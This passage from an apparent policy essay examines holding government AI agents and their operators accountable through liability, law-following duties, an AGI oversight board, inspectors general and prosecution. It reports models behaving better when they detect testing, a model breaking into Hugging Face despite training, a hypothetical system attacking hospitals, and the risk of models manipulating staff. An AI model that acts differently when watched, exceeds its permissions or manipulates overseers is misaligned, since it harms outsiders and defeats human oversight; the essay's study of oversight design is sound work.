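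Human officials may refuse because they fear prison or have a bad conscience. An AI henchman has no such reasons and considers only whether its boss will get into trouble. Replacing officials with such agents could remove even the limited legal protection that people have now. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes an inmate for a disrespectful remark by forging a doctor's note. The pharmacist then stops the inmate's medicine, and the inmate loses much of his sight. The state is immune, but the inmate can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf.

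Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The inmate can't sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". Without a liable official, the state has nobody to indemnify. The pharmacist was deceived and isn't liable either, so the inmate gets nothing for the same injury.

At an Institute for Law & AI workshop on law-following AI, held in Cambridge in August 2025, more than forty scholars disagreed about whether liability could restrain companies. Some thought existing rules on employers could be adapted, while others pointed out that insurers had done little to improve cybersecurity. But few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human agents, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

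Laws impose duties on persons, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for an AI agent to break one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers the shortcut of asking whether a human who did the same thing would have acted illegally. That works badly for an agent that copies itself or deals with hundreds of people at once, because no human could do the same thing. The institute prefers to give agents legal duties of their own but no rights.

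A more basic criticism is that nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the legal side is feasible, citing Spanish investment funds, which can owe duties and be sued although they are not legal persons, but she doubts the technical side. In experiments, capable models have recognized that researchers were testing them and behaved better during the tests. An agent could pass a legal examination in the same way and break the law once oversight weakened, which she calls "performative compliance". She also argues that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit needs the kind of moral judgment that law-following AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

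The Hugging Face break-in supports her view, since it happened even though OpenAI had trained its models not to hack outsiders. She would therefore combine better tests with monitoring after deployment and limits on what the agent can do. This is sensible, but it means no longer relying only on the agent's respect for the law.

Even a perfectly obedient agent needs someone to tell it what the law is. In February 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that makes his and the attorney general's legal opinions "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that presidents have long had the final say on legal questions within the executive branch, but normally let somewhat detached lawyers review their plans first. It argues that the administration has set out to remove that check, partly by dismissing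 lawyers who might object.

Suppose the president asks an AI agent to read a rival's emails, and the attorney general has written that this is legal. An agent that treats her opinion as the law will do it, while one that predicts what a court would decide will probably refuse. But much of what the executive does never reaches a court, so there may be few rulings for the second agent to learn from. The executive would also be the customer, so it could buy agents that follow the attorney general's opinions. The Pentagon has already threatened to force Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance.

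O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could also let people sue the United States for harm caused by its AI henchmen. That would let someone outside the executive enforce the rule, though it brings back the problem that officials don't pay the damages.

In the hospital case, a law-following system would have refused to attack the hospitals, because hacking them is a crime no matter who orders it. But a rule requiring agents to be certified before deployment would have come too late, because the system reached the hospitals while the laboratory was still testing it. Laboratories would also need to contain their systems, and someone would need the power to make them do so.

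### A board with power to stop training

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the US government could run a single national AGI project more safely, without recommending such a project. She wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before and after the main stage of training, before internal use, and whenever a model gets new permissions. At each point, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. Approval would require a supermajority of the board.

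Version B would have to pass this test because connecting the system to outside networks is a new permission. To choose speed, the officials would have had to persuade most of the board that the risk to outsiders was acceptable.

The plan would also let any member of the technical staff ask for an immediate halt to a training run, which a single designated colleague would carry out. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

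She models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints that board's expert members with the Senate's approval. She wants the AGI board to have stronger powers, because the Energy Department must respond to the safety board's recommendations but can reject them. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

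Hastings-Woodhouse admits that researchers can't yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A conscientious board might therefore stop the project for a long time. A president who had started the project to beat a rival would have a strong motive to replace the board, and the Supreme Court has increasingly favored the president's power to dismiss officials. In June 2025 Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the body whose powers are most like those she has in mind.

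A board could lose its independence less visibly even if its members kept their seats. Few people understand the most capable AI systems, and the project might already employ most of those people. Board members drawn from the rest would depend on the project's staff for information and might share the fear of losing to a rival. Congress could let an outsider, such as a state affected by the tests, ask a court to enforce the board's decisions. Otherwise, a president who ignored the board would face mainly political trouble.

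### Auditors inside the government

Someone also has to check whether the laboratory is following its rules. Federal agencies have inspectors general, who can demand documents, investigate whistleblowers' complaints and report to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks ordinary ones would lack the technical knowledge and proposes a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. She also proposes a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. It would work apart from the people who manage the risk, because managers who want to proceed may persuade themselves that the danger is small.

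In version A, an inspector who visited before the test might have discovered that nobody had carried out the directive. That would have helped the thirty patients more than any lawsuit. But an inspector general can only report the problem, not disconnect the system.

Independence is again the weak point. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Government Accountability Office might be a safer choice because it answers to Congress, but only if the executive lets it into a secret laboratory.

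AI could also make audits harder. Many government scandals became public because an employee talked, and Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* warns that AI agents will by default keep their employer's secrets. It asks whether engineers could build government agents that automatically report abuses to Congress. The idea is attractive, but the executive branch would buy and configure the agents meant to report on it, and a congressional committee controlled by the president's party might not want to read the reports.

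### Prosecuting officials

Officials must serve prison sentences themselves, whereas the Treasury pays damages. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts but did not extend it to the people who carry out their orders.

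Existing criminal laws don't fit AI accidents well. The main federal statute on officials who violate people's rights applies only when they act willfully, and the person who forgot to isolate the system in version A did not act willfully. Congress could make it a crime to knowingly connect a system without the board's approval. This narrow offense would be easier to defend than a general crime of carelessness, which might lead the best engineers to work elsewhere and others to hide their mistakes.

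The attorney general decides whether to bring federal charges, and the president can pardon anyone convicted of a federal crime. Officials may have a written opinion from the Justice Department that their plan is legal, which in practice makes prosecution very unlikely. So federal criminal law deters officials mainly when they expect a hostile administration to take office before the time limit for prosecution runs out and don't expect a pardon first.

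The president cannot pardon state crimes, however. Ohio could charge a federal official with reckless homicide, and he would reply that the Constitution protects federal officers who do what federal law authorizes and no more than is necessary. That defense would be quite strong in version B but weaker in version A, where the official violated a federal directive.

Idaho tried this after an FBI sniper, Lon Horiuchi, killed Vicki Weaver during a siege at her family's cabin in 1992. The federal government did not prosecute him, but a county prosecutor charged him with involuntary manslaughter. In June 2001 an appeals court ruled by six votes to five that the case could go ahead. By then the county had elected a new prosecutor, who dropped the charge within days.
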